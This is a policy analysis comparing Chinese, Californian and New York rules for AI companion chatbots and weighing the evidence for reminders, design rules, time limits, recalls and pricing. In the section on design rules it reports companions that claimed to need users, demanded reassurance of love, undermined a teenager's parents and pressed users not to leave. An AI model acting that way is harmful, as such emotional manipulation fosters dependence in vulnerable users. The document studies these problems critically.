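New York's law is written as design regulation, but companies could find it cheaper to exclude minors than to build a chatbot that reliably avoids all twelve features. The Business Council, a business lobby, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version "would effectively ban minors" from useful technology. The law's supporters have described it in similar terms, and the State Senate headed a page about the bill's progress *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

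Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, AB 1064, for much the same reason. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he warned that the bill's broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors, who need to learn how to use AI safely.

This risk is real. Three large Chinese chatbots suspended features around the time China's rules began, although those rules let companion chatbots stay on sale. If the same happens in New York, some substitutes should be harder to find, because the state's law covers almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation. That includes general-purpose chatbots, which a narrower law on "companions" might have missed.

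Age checks add to the pressure to exclude minors. New York's law protects users whom a company actually knows to be minors, but it also bars the company from offering the twelve features until an age check shows that the user is an adult. California lets companies skip age checks if they give every user the protections for children.

The table compares the main duties. It includes New York's first law, and for California it shows the rules from July 2027.

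| Duty | China | California | New York | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No romantic companions for minors | Yes | Reasonable measures | Yes | Prohibition |
| No designing for dependence | All ages | Only specific tactics, for minors | Only if it overrides safety, for minors | Design regulation |
| No claims to have emotions | No | Reasonable measures, for minors | For minors | Design regulation |
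| Limits on memory | No | Off by default for most minors | For minors | Design regulation |
| Notifications off | No | By default for minors | No | Design regulation |
| Limits on time | An option in minor mode | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it | No | Harm reduction |
| Notices that the chatbot is an AI | All ages | Minors, and adults who might be misled | All ages | Harm reduction |
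| Reminders about time or breaks | Every two hours, all ages | For minors, no set interval | No | Harm reduction |
| Help in a crisis | All ages | All ages | All ages | Harm reduction |

Risk assessments and audits don't fit any of these types, because they regulate how a company works rather than its product or how people use it.

### Do reminders change behaviour?

No published trial seems to have tested whether regular reminders that "this is an AI" change how people use a companion chatbot, though all twelve state laws and China's require such reminders in some form.

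The closest experimental evidence comes from two randomised studies in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). In these studies, 492 people had online text conversations designed to help strangers become close quickly. The replies came from either a person or a language model, and the researchers varied which one participants believed they were talking to. When the conversations were about emotional subjects, participants felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only if they thought the AI was human.

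A label can therefore affect how close people feel to a new conversation partner. But the participants who saw no AI label had been misled. People who download a companion app already know that it is AI, so telling them again adds no information. For example, the user who believed that "Rui" could exist only in GPT-4o knew that Rui was software.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could even lead some people to confide in it more. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), an exploratory study, found that people disclosed more to an AI when they saw it as non-human but also felt that it followed their way of thinking, perhaps because they felt understood without being judged. The study can't show whether these perceptions led people to disclose more, because those who had confided a lot may then have rated the AI as more like them. Still, if being non-human is part of a chatbot's appeal to some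 people, a notice saying so may not put them off.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study the public health effects of technology, go further and argue that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who turns to a companion chatbot because nobody else will listen may not be helped by being told that it isn't really listening. Their paper is an opinion piece rather than a trial, and they don't want to abandon reminders altogether. They want studies of how the wording affects emotional dependence, Michigan State University (2026) reports.

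Notices are easier to defend where people might be deceived. A young child may not understand what a chatbot is, and an adult may not realise that a stranger on a dating site is software. For people attached to a companion they know is artificial, the research review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* suggests combining continuing disclosure with limits on the interaction.

Slightly more evidence supports break prompts. Some brief interruptions reduced gambling in experiments, though the results were mixed. The effect may not carry over to chatbots, because a gambler who pauses can notice mounting losses, while someone enjoying a conversation may have no similar reason to stop.

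The long intervals are another weakness. Under SB 243, a teenager who chats for two hours and 45 minutes after school and again before bed gets no break prompt, despite five and a half hours of use. China's two-hour interval would require a prompt in both sessions, but the Chinese measures don't define continuous use, so a company might restart the count after even a short break.

Companies could test these reminders quickly by showing them to a random half of users after one hour, then comparing how long both groups chatted that day and how they slept. China's reminder can also be tested without a control group. If it works, unusually many sessions should end just after the two-hour mark, and records from before July 2026 should show no such spike. The lack of a spike would be strong evidence that users ignore the message, but a spike wouldn't prove that people chatted less overall, since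 they might come back ten minutes later.

### The evidence for design rules and time limits

Rules on how a companion talks have better evidence, at least for reducing attachment. New York's bans on claimed emotions and personal relationships target much the same qualities that increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmer and colder chatbots. But warmth had no detectable effect on mental health, so the trial gives little reason to expect the bans to improve it.

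Users have described chatbot behavior that closely matches what the new laws restrict. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described companions that said they needed the user and called the relationship irreplaceable. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. When another participant's parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious it was to her. New York bans emotional appeals to minors, and California requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming a special understanding of a child. The interviews show that companions do send such messages, but not how often.

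The rules against trying to keep users who want to leave have the clearest experimental support, which comes from De Freitas and colleagues' test of chatbots' replies to users' goodbyes. But these rules won't reduce total use much.

The evidence for turning off memory and notifications is weak, since short experiments with each found little effect. Turning off memory could still help users by making it easier to switch to another app or quit, but it would also make the chatbot worse at tasks unrelated to attachment.

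No direct evidence from chatbots supports California's time limits either. China's 2021 gaming limit probably reduced minors' play, but brought no clear improvement in sleep, grades or health. California's limit is much looser, which has the advantage of mainly restricting the heaviest users. Most children who use chatbots for a few minutes at a time will never reach it.

A ban on virtual partners could miss much of the harm, since the Reddit posts Agarwal and colleagues studied suggest that a companion doesn't have to be romantic to disrupt someone's life. But the ban has a separate justification, because many people would object to a company selling a simulated girlfriend to a 13-year-old even if he didn't become dependent on it.

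All twelve states require crisis protocols, but only two of their laws mention evidence or clinical practice. Tobey and colleagues note that Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise when deciding how to help someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, and that Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring such thoughts. In the other ten states, a company could apparently comply by showing a phone number, without checking whether anyone calls it.

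As with the experiments on feeds, most of the evidence on companions comes from adults, although the strictest American rules apply only to children.

### Little protection for adults outside China

A Californian who turns 18 loses nearly all these protections. Companies will still need a protocol for users who mention suicide, and will have to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. But they can store everything an adult tells the chatbot, send notifications all night and have the chatbot beg the user to stay. Adults in New York also get regular notices that they are talking to an AI, and Washington's law, which takes effect in 2027, will bar chatbots from telling users of any age that they are human. None of these rules limits how hard companies can try to keep adults talking to a companion chatbot.

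China's rules against inducing dependence and making it hard for users to exit apply at every age. China also requires companies to guide older users and to contact a guardian or emergency contact if any user appears to be in serious danger. The contact requirement goes well beyond what many adults would accept, since people may confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone.

In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) blame existing American law and bargaining with the technology industry for the lack of stronger rules for all users. They argue that companion chatbots gradually weaken people's ability to make their own decisions, so regulators should not assume that adults can protect themselves once they have the facts. They write from a Chinese university and view state intervention more favourably than many Americans would.

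Adults have a strong claim to choose their own company, even artificial company, and there is no good evidence that most users come to harm. These are reasons to oppose time limits and bans, but not every rule. Requiring companion chatbots to let users leave without pressing them to stay wouldn't restrict contented users and would help people who are trying to stop.

California's protections for children may unintentionally cover some adults. A company that chooses not to check ages has to treat every user as a child until it knows otherwise, so an adult could face the same two-hour limit. Some adults might welcome the limit, though most would presumably prove their age to lift it.

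### Lawsuits and enforcement

Lawsuits began before most of these laws existed. Xin and colleagues discuss the two best-known cases, Garcia v. Character.AI and Raine v. OpenAI, each of which followed a teenager's suicide. The New York State Senate notes that Character.AI and Google had settled several lawsuits over chatbots by early 2026. Settlements can compensate families without years of litigation, but they do not establish whether a chatbot's design caused the harm.

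Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Kentucky isn't one of the twelve states with a companion chatbot law, so the lawsuit must rely on other legislation.

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws, ABC News reports. These laws cover people of any age, so the case could protect adults more than the new chatbot laws do. But it will take time, and the allegations are not evidence of how often ChatGPT causes harm.

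New York took a gentle approach to its first law at first. In November 2025, Hochul sent AI companies an open letter reminding them that the law had taken effect, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). The second law has much stronger penalties. The attorney general can ask a court to make a company destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could cost the company far more than a fine. California's penalties reach $15,000 per affected child for intentional violations, so the maximum penalty for two children would be enough to match China's maximum fine.

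In China, the rules seem to have changed the market before anyone needed to enforce them. The operators of the three large chatbots had announced suspensions by the day the rules took effect, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Large companies had good reason to be cautious because they had other products to protect. A small developer whose only product is a companion chatbot would lose much more by withdrawing it, and may be harder for regulators to find.

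Regulators could easily check compliance with some of the new rules. New York's attorney general could use accounts registered to 15-year-olds to send chatbots automated goodbyes every month, like those in De Freitas and colleagues' study. Checking for flattery would be harder because investigators would first have to agree on what counts as flattery.

New York's rules start in January 2027, and California's main rules start in July that year. Researchers could use the six months in between to compare teenagers in the two states, but they would need to survey both groups before January.

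## Where the comparison with drugs and gambling holds and where it fails

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a dangerous medical device off the market, but no American agency has that power over an AI companion. Gaia Bernstein (2026) argues that one should have it in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution. Alex Ambrose (2026), of the technology think tank ITIF, takes nearly the opposite view in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. She thinks many chatbot bills copy ineffective social media rules and would cut children off from useful tools.

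### Approvals and recalls

American law treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would regulate AI companions according to their effect on health, whatever the maker intended. Before launching a companion, a company would have to show that the product has guardrails on subjects such as suicide, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships.

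Many AI companions are already on sale, so Bernstein considers recalls more urgent than approvals. A regulator could make a company withdraw a companion until it was safe. She expects such orders to be rare, because makers of cars and medical devices usually recall faulty products themselves when they know a regulator could force them to. Carmakers already do some recalls by remote software update, and a chatbot company could do the same. Companies would also have to report harm and changes in how people use their products.

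Bernstein argues that proposed bans on AI companions for minors are really recalls, since a company could return with a safer design. That description is generous, because a recall normally follows evidence about a particular product, and an agency decides when the fault is fixed. The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would keep under-18s away from every chatbot that simulates friendship. A company could offer its product to minors again only by removing the companionship, even if the original was safe.

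Her economic argument is stronger. A company that makes its companion less engaging may lose users to more engaging rivals, so even a well-meaning company has reason to wait for a rule that applies to all of them.

### The case against copying social media rules

Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills as of August 2026. She opposes bans, time limits, warning labels and age checks for all users. She argues that children can get around a time limit by using a second account or a parent's, and that most people will click past a warning as they do with cookie banners. She prefers parental controls, crisis protocols, and a "child flag" that parents could set on a device and that apps with age-restricted content would have to check.

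She also rejects comparisons with alcohol and tobacco. She argues that every brand of cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ from one another, and that no research shows chatbots damaging health on a similar scale. Both points are correct, but they don't rule out a comparison with gambling. Slot machines contain no harmful compounds either, yet psychiatrists recognise gambling disorder as an addiction.

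Ambrose accepts that some designs, including loot boxes and daily login rewards, manipulate children. She would let parents control these features. The record of optional gambling limits suggests that few parents would use these controls unprompted, and many Chinese parents helped their children get around a compulsory limit.

Her defence of flattery is weaker. She cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred flattering AI models even when the advice was bad, and concludes that people want affirming language. But people can enjoy flattery and later regret following the advice, and engagement metrics don't capture that difference.

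Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, is more optimistic than Ambrose about borrowing from social media regulation. Wu finds that age restrictions and procedures for removing harmful content could work for companions, within the limits of the technology used to enforce them. Wu expects lawsuits and antitrust measures to help with addictive design, but is unsure what effect legislation would have. In the first months of Australia's age limit, many platforms failed to check ages, which fits Wu's caution.

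### No standard dose

Use of AI companions is harder to measure than drinking. A British unit of alcohol is 8 grams of ethanol, whether it comes in cider or whisky, but an hour with an AI companion could be a bedtime story, a quarrel with a simulated boyfriend or practice for a job interview. There is also no agreed diagnosis that would show when use had become a disorder.

This mainly weakens the case for mandatory time limits, because any number of hours will be too strict for some users and too loose for others. It also weakens the case for Bernstein's approval test, which would need a definition of "excessive use". It affects rules on specific tactics much less, because a regulator can forbid an AI companion from begging users to stay without knowing how many hours are safe.

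Gambling regulators face a milder version of the same problem. Losing £100 can be trivial for one player and disastrous for another, but money is a common unit, and Britain was able to use it to cap stakes. Regulators could require chatbot companies to measure lost sleep or failed attempts to quit instead of relying on hours of use, but these measures are hard to turn into a limit that software can enforce.

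### A product that changes after approval

Approval takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). A chatbot company may change its model or instructions every week. Requiring a new trial for each change would delay improvements, including safety fixes, by years, but without new trials the approved version would soon be out of date. Bernstein recognises this and wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use.

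A companion also adapts to each user, so a problem may appear only after months of conversation. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) uses the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that develop through use and that nobody could fully specify beforehand. For example, a contented user might become dependent on the chatbot after his wife dies, and laws that protect only fixed groups, such as minors, would not cover him.

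Approval trials can also miss rare harms. Suppose an AI companion seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people would have a 74% chance of including no such case, but a service with 20 million users would have about 2,000. Drug regulators have this problem too, and OxyContin was an approved medicine.

Constant change therefore makes approval before launch less effective, along with bans on narrowly defined features, which a company can redesign. But it makes recalls more practical. A chatbot company can alter every copy on its servers overnight, while Purdue could not reach the pills already in people's cupboards. However, an overnight change would give dependent users no time to prepare. Bernstein notes that adults have been very distressed when updates altered their AI companions, and sees this as a reason to act before more people become attached.

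### Benefits that a regulator would have to weigh

Ambrose points out that chatbots are available at any hour, and that more than 122 million Americans live in areas with too few mental-health professionals. Bernstein herself cites a study of students in which 3% said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Such reports can't show that companion chatbots prevent suicide, but that benefit would matter even if it were rare.

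The potential benefits of AI products weaken the case for prohibition most, because a ban removes good uses along with bad ones. The comparison with medicine still holds, since doctors prescribe methadone even though patients depend on it. The FDA requires evidence that a drug is both safe and effective. Bernstein's approval test lists three harms to avoid and no benefits to weigh against them, so in this respect it would be stricter than drug regulation. A test closer to the FDA's would let a company argue that its companion's help to isolated people outweighs some dependence, but the company would have to prove that the help is real.

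### Substitutes, including models run at home

Bernstein proposes regulating companies based abroad through Apple and Google, which could remove illegal AI companions from their American app stores. She also mentions payment restrictions, which the United States has used against online gambling. Norway's experience with foreign casinos suggests they can help. But a general-purpose chatbot will often play a friend or partner if asked, and removing it from an app store would affect far more people than the few who use it that way.

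Open-weight models are even harder to control. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone with a suitable computer can download a model and run it at home. The user can instruct it to play any character. No company checks the user's age, enforces a time limit or keeps a log, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

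People can run a model at home, which weakens prohibition, mandatory limits and recalls, because these all depend on controlling the supplier. Design rules are less affected, because users have little reason to leave a commercial companion they still like. Setting up a model at home takes some effort, which will deter most casual users. Those who persist may be the most attached, just as many people who repeatedly pay illegal gambling sites have gambling problems.

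Switching to a downloaded model may still be less harmful than switching from OxyContin to heroin. A downloaded model might lack safeguards for someone who is suicidal, which is a serious risk. But it sends no notifications unless the user sets them up, and no company is running experiments to make that user stay longer. Whether the switch does more harm than good probably depends on the user.

### When a design rule restricts speech

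American courts may decide that feeds and chatbots are protected speech, a constitutional protection that faster slot machines don't have. Most of the relevant rulings concern social media. In 2024 California passed SB 976, which restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents, and the trade group NetChoice sued. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025), writing for a federal appeals court, left most of the law in place. He held that some personalised feeds may be expressive, depending on how each one works.

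Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own challenges. In August 2026 the trial judge, Davila, refused to block the feed rules (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). On this view, removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgment, but predicting that someone will watch another cat video does not. The companies appealed, and Davila would not suspend the rules during the appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026).

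These are preliminary rulings, so courts could still reverse them.

| Rule for minors' accounts | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the number of likes by default | Federal appeals court, 2025 | Blocked |
| Make accounts private by default | Federal appeals court, 2025 | Allowed |
| Restrict notifications | Federal court in California, 2024 | Blocked |
| No personalised feed without a parent's consent | Federal court in California, 2026 | Allowed |
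| One hour a day by default, in California | Federal court in California, 2026 | Allowed |
| One hour a day by default, in Virginia | Federal court in Virginia, 2026 | Blocked |

The rule on likes failed because it singled out information to hide. Courts call such a rule "content-based" and usually accept it only if nothing less restrictive would work. The privacy rule applied regardless of a post's content, so it faced an easier test.

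A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit and thought NetChoice was likely to win on free-speech grounds (Kalau, 2026). California's two-hour default for companion chatbots could face the same challenge. Other courts have ruled more favorably for states. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' social media use, a ruling that Masnick and Gellis describe with dismay in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt.

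The law on chatbots is even less settled. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the case against Character.AI, the judge allowed claims of defective design to proceed. She said only that she was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", a limit Goldman emphasises in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. Bernstein reads more into the case, taking it as a sign that courts won't treat a companion's output as protected speech. The case settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, so no appeals court ruled on whether such output is protected.

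Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many chatbot outputs are protected. EFF warns that if no outputs were protected, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. That is a good reason to be cautious about New York's law, which forbids chatbots from expressing personal opinions to minors.

Rules on what a companion may say are therefore the most vulnerable to free speech challenges. That is unfortunate, because trials suggest that a chatbot's manner affects attachment more than its memory does. Bans and time limits are also vulnerable, since they cut users off from lawful speech as well as harmful speech. Rules on autoplay or recommendation methods look safer, at least under Davila's reasoning. It would be harder to argue that a chatbot only mirrors its users, because it writes the words itself.

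Lawsuits over design may avoid some of these problems. The judge in the Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube denied the companies a new trial in June 2026. She also rejected their argument that they were shielded by Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what users post (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). This supports Wu's view that litigation may achieve more than legislation, though only after someone has been harmed.

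### What companies' records could show

Researchers in Oregon had to estimate the spread of fentanyl from drugs that police had seized. A chatbot company already knows when each account was active, how many messages it sent and which version of the product it used, but regulators lack access to this data. Bernstein argues that the cost of collecting it is a poor objection to monitoring, because companies gather it for their own purposes.

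Companies could also test a rule on a random group of users before a government imposes it on everyone. Allcott and colleagues found that people's emotional state improved by 0.04 standard deviations when they left Instagram. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that small, researchers would need about 10,000 people in each of two groups, or one in 500 users of a service with ten million. Few drug or gambling studies could recruit so many people so cheaply.

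Usage records alone would not be enough, because they don't show whether users were harmed, whether they switched to a rival or whether a child was using a parent's account. They can also be extremely private. Ambrose warns that giving parents their children's chat logs could endanger teenagers whose parents don't have their interests at heart. Most evaluations could avoid this risk by using session times and survey answers instead of conversation text.

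Getting even simple figures may require litigation. California's SB 976 required platforms to disclose each year how many minors used them, but the trial court blocked that requirement in 2024 and the state did not appeal. Confidential reports to a regulator might be easier to defend than public disclosure, but the companies could challenge those too.

### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

Pricing is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce harm from alcohol, according to *Connecting Methods to Policy*, but the new laws on AI companions and feeds don't use it. On 1 May 2018 Scotland made it illegal to sell alcohol for less than 50p a unit, so a bottle of vodka with 26 units had to cost at least £13. England had no such rule, so researchers could compare the two countries.

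Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, compared monthly figures from 2012 to 2020. They estimate that Scotland's minimum price reduced deaths caused entirely by alcohol by 13.4% (margin of error 8.3% to 18.4%), or about 156 deaths a year. Hospital admissions fell by an estimated 4.1%, but this was not statistically significant.

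Alcohol sales fell by only 3% under the 50p minimum unit price, but deaths could fall much further because the rule raised the price of the cheapest alcohol, which the heaviest drinkers buy most. It targeted those drinkers far more precisely than a cap on everyone's drinking would have. *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (Holmes, Morris and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, even with the 50p minimum in place, people drinking at harmful levels bought 58% of their alcohol for less than 60p a unit, compared with 28% for moderate drinkers.

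The evidence is stronger than for most gambling policies, because the study measured deaths and compared Scotland with England. But the pandemic began during the study, and alcohol deaths rose in both countries towards the end, so the estimate depends on how closely England matches what would have happened in Scotland without the policy. The effect on dependent drinkers is less clear, because deaths from alcohol dependence fell by 23% but hospital admissions for it rose by 7%.

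Inflation weakens a fixed minimum price, and Scotland raised its minimum to 65p in September 2024. Holmes and colleagues predict that the increase will reduce drinking by 12% compared with keeping the minimum at 50p in real terms. That figure comes from a model, so it is much less certain than the measured fall in deaths.

### A price for a free product

Regulators can't directly apply a minimum price to a free feed. AI companions often charge a subscription, but a flat fee makes each extra hour free. Charging by the message would discourage long sessions, but it would cost the most for people who can't stop and for isolated people who benefit.

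A government could instead charge the company for heavy use. Suppose an app earns 10 cents in advertising for each hour someone uses it, and pays a levy of 15 cents for each hour beyond two in a day. A user who stops after two hours would bring in 20 cents. One who stays for five would bring in 50 cents but cost 45 cents in levies, leaving 5 cents. The company's engineers would then have a reason to help people stop, and light users would notice no difference.

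Nobody knows whether this would work as well as Scotland's minimum price. The levy would be based on hours of use, which are a flawed measure of harm, and companies might respond by charging heavy users or ignoring second accounts. Substitution would also be a problem. Scotland's rule covers every alcoholic drink in proportion to its strength, so drinkers can't escape it by switching from cider to vodka. A levy on companion apps alone would favour general-purpose chatbots, while a levy on all chatbots would also tax uses such as homework.

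Limits on advertising would be simpler. Two bills in the US Congress would restrict chatbot advertising. The CHATBOT Act would ban targeted advertising, and the Youth AI Privacy Act would ban all advertising. Without advertising, an extra hour of chat would earn a company nothing directly. Ambrose objects that advertising pays for free services, which poorer families need most. Companies that sell subscriptions would still profit from attachment, because attached users are more likely to renew.
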